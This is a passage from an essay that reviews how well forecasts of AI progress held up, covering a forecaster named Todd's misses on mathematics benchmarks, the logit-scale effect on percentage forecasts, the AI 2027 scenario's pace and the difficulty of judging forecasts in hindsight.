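Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. According to Todd, the median forecast in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was that AI would first solve a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to check it. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems whose answers are known and having new ideas. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto,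 bet in 2025 against AI writing a paper good enough for a top journal. He had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

Todd traces his errors to two causes. One was that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new. The other concerned percentages. A score s that improves steadily often does so in terms of

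ln(s / (1 − s)),

which rises slowly in percentage points near the bottom of the scale and much faster in the middle. Going from 2 to 4 percent adds 0.71 to this quantity, and going from 10 to 20 adds 0.81, while going from 10 to 12 adds only 0.20. A forecaster who sees a score creep from 2 to 4 percent and expects another two points next year has therefore predicted a severe slowdown without realising it. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards.

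Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that when they said "six months", a range of six to 18 months would have been more accurate. Events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario *AI 2027* predicted, so something it placed 20 months in the future would take between 22 and 29 months. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

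### Too slow to change, or surprised once?

The table doesn't by itself show that forecasters changed their minds too little, because the five measures are not independent tests. Better models raise all of them. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 had reasonably thought there was a 40 percent chance that the fast trend would continue. Her median forecasts would have followed the slower trend, and when the fast one continued, she would have missed on all five measures because of a single event to which she had given a 40 percent chance.

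Todd's halfway forecasts have the same difficulty, because a number midway between two trends will be wrong whichever trend continues. The miss alone therefore doesn't prove that he weighed the evidence badly. He could have avoided this by giving each trend a probability and saying what he expected under each.

Comparing forecasts made at different times gives better evidence that forecasters updated too slowly. The olympiad result in July 2025 showed that forecasters in 2022 had expected too little progress. The panel's forecasts for the end of 2026, including those Todd made in August 2025, were still too low. If forecasters had learned enough from the first miss, their later forecasts should have been about as likely to be too high as too low. These are only two rounds, with partly different people, but they suggest that forecasters were learning too slowly about tests of mathematics and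 programming.

Caplan revised his forecast by a large amount as soon as he had strong evidence. He might have asked earlier how ChatGPT's predecessors would have done on his midterm, and so learned something about the rate of improvement before he saw GPT-4's result.

### From test scores to general AI

The forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores were mostly right about its economic effects. Todd says he and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Definitions of general AI like Irpan's require it to do nearly all valuable work, so predicting when it will arrive may be more like predicting economic effects than predicting test scores.

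AI scores on FrontierMath reached 94 percent about 13 months after Todd predicted 97 percent for 2030, so progress was four or five times as fast as he expected. This doesn't justify dividing the expected wait for general AI by four or five unless progress on everything else it needs, such as learning on the job and working reliably for weeks, is equally far ahead of expectations. The result is weak evidence about those other abilities for anyone who already expected AI to become good at mathematics early.

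Some survey questions about AI's progress are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that its experts gave a 23 percent chance to rapid progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* now makes clear that the institute had asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. That share can differ a lot from the probability of rapid progress. If every expert were certain that 23 percent of the panel would hold that opinion whatever happened, the average answer would be 23 percent, even though nobody had given a probability for rapid progress. The institute corrected its wording after a critic pointed this out.

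### Judging forecasts after the event

Todd published his review in October 2026, but several of the forecasts were for the end of December. By October, a score could already have passed a forecast of 32 percent, but it still had time to reach a forecast of 100 percent. An early review will therefore find more forecasts that were too slow than too fast, even if forecasters made both mistakes equally often. This affects the overall count, but it doesn't account for FrontierMath, where the score passed Todd's forecast a year early.

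Hindsight also makes vague predictions easier to praise. Todd acknowledges that the numbers in his March 2025 article were not formal forecasts, and he judges that about three were on track and three or four were too slow. He allows company leaders six to 18 months for every six they predict, a range he could choose only after seeing how late they were. He also names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy". But when hundreds of public figures make bold claims about AI, somebody will be right about almost anything, so Schmidt's success needs to be weighed against his other predictions.

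People can disagree about whether even a precise forecast has come true. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet that within three years an AI would be able to draw complicated scenes correctly from a description, including every detail for at least three of five prompts. That September he claimed victory based on images from a Google model, but an independent evaluation found that they did not meet the terms. Other models fell short in January 2024. Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-4o met the terms in June 2025, at the deadline.

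In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. His deadline has passed, so we know he was too optimistic. The median forecast of 2042 in the latest survey could be wrong by just as much, but nobody can score it yet. If we looked only at general-AI forecasts whose dates have passed, nearly all of them would be too early, because we can't identify the forecasts that are too late until general AI arrives.
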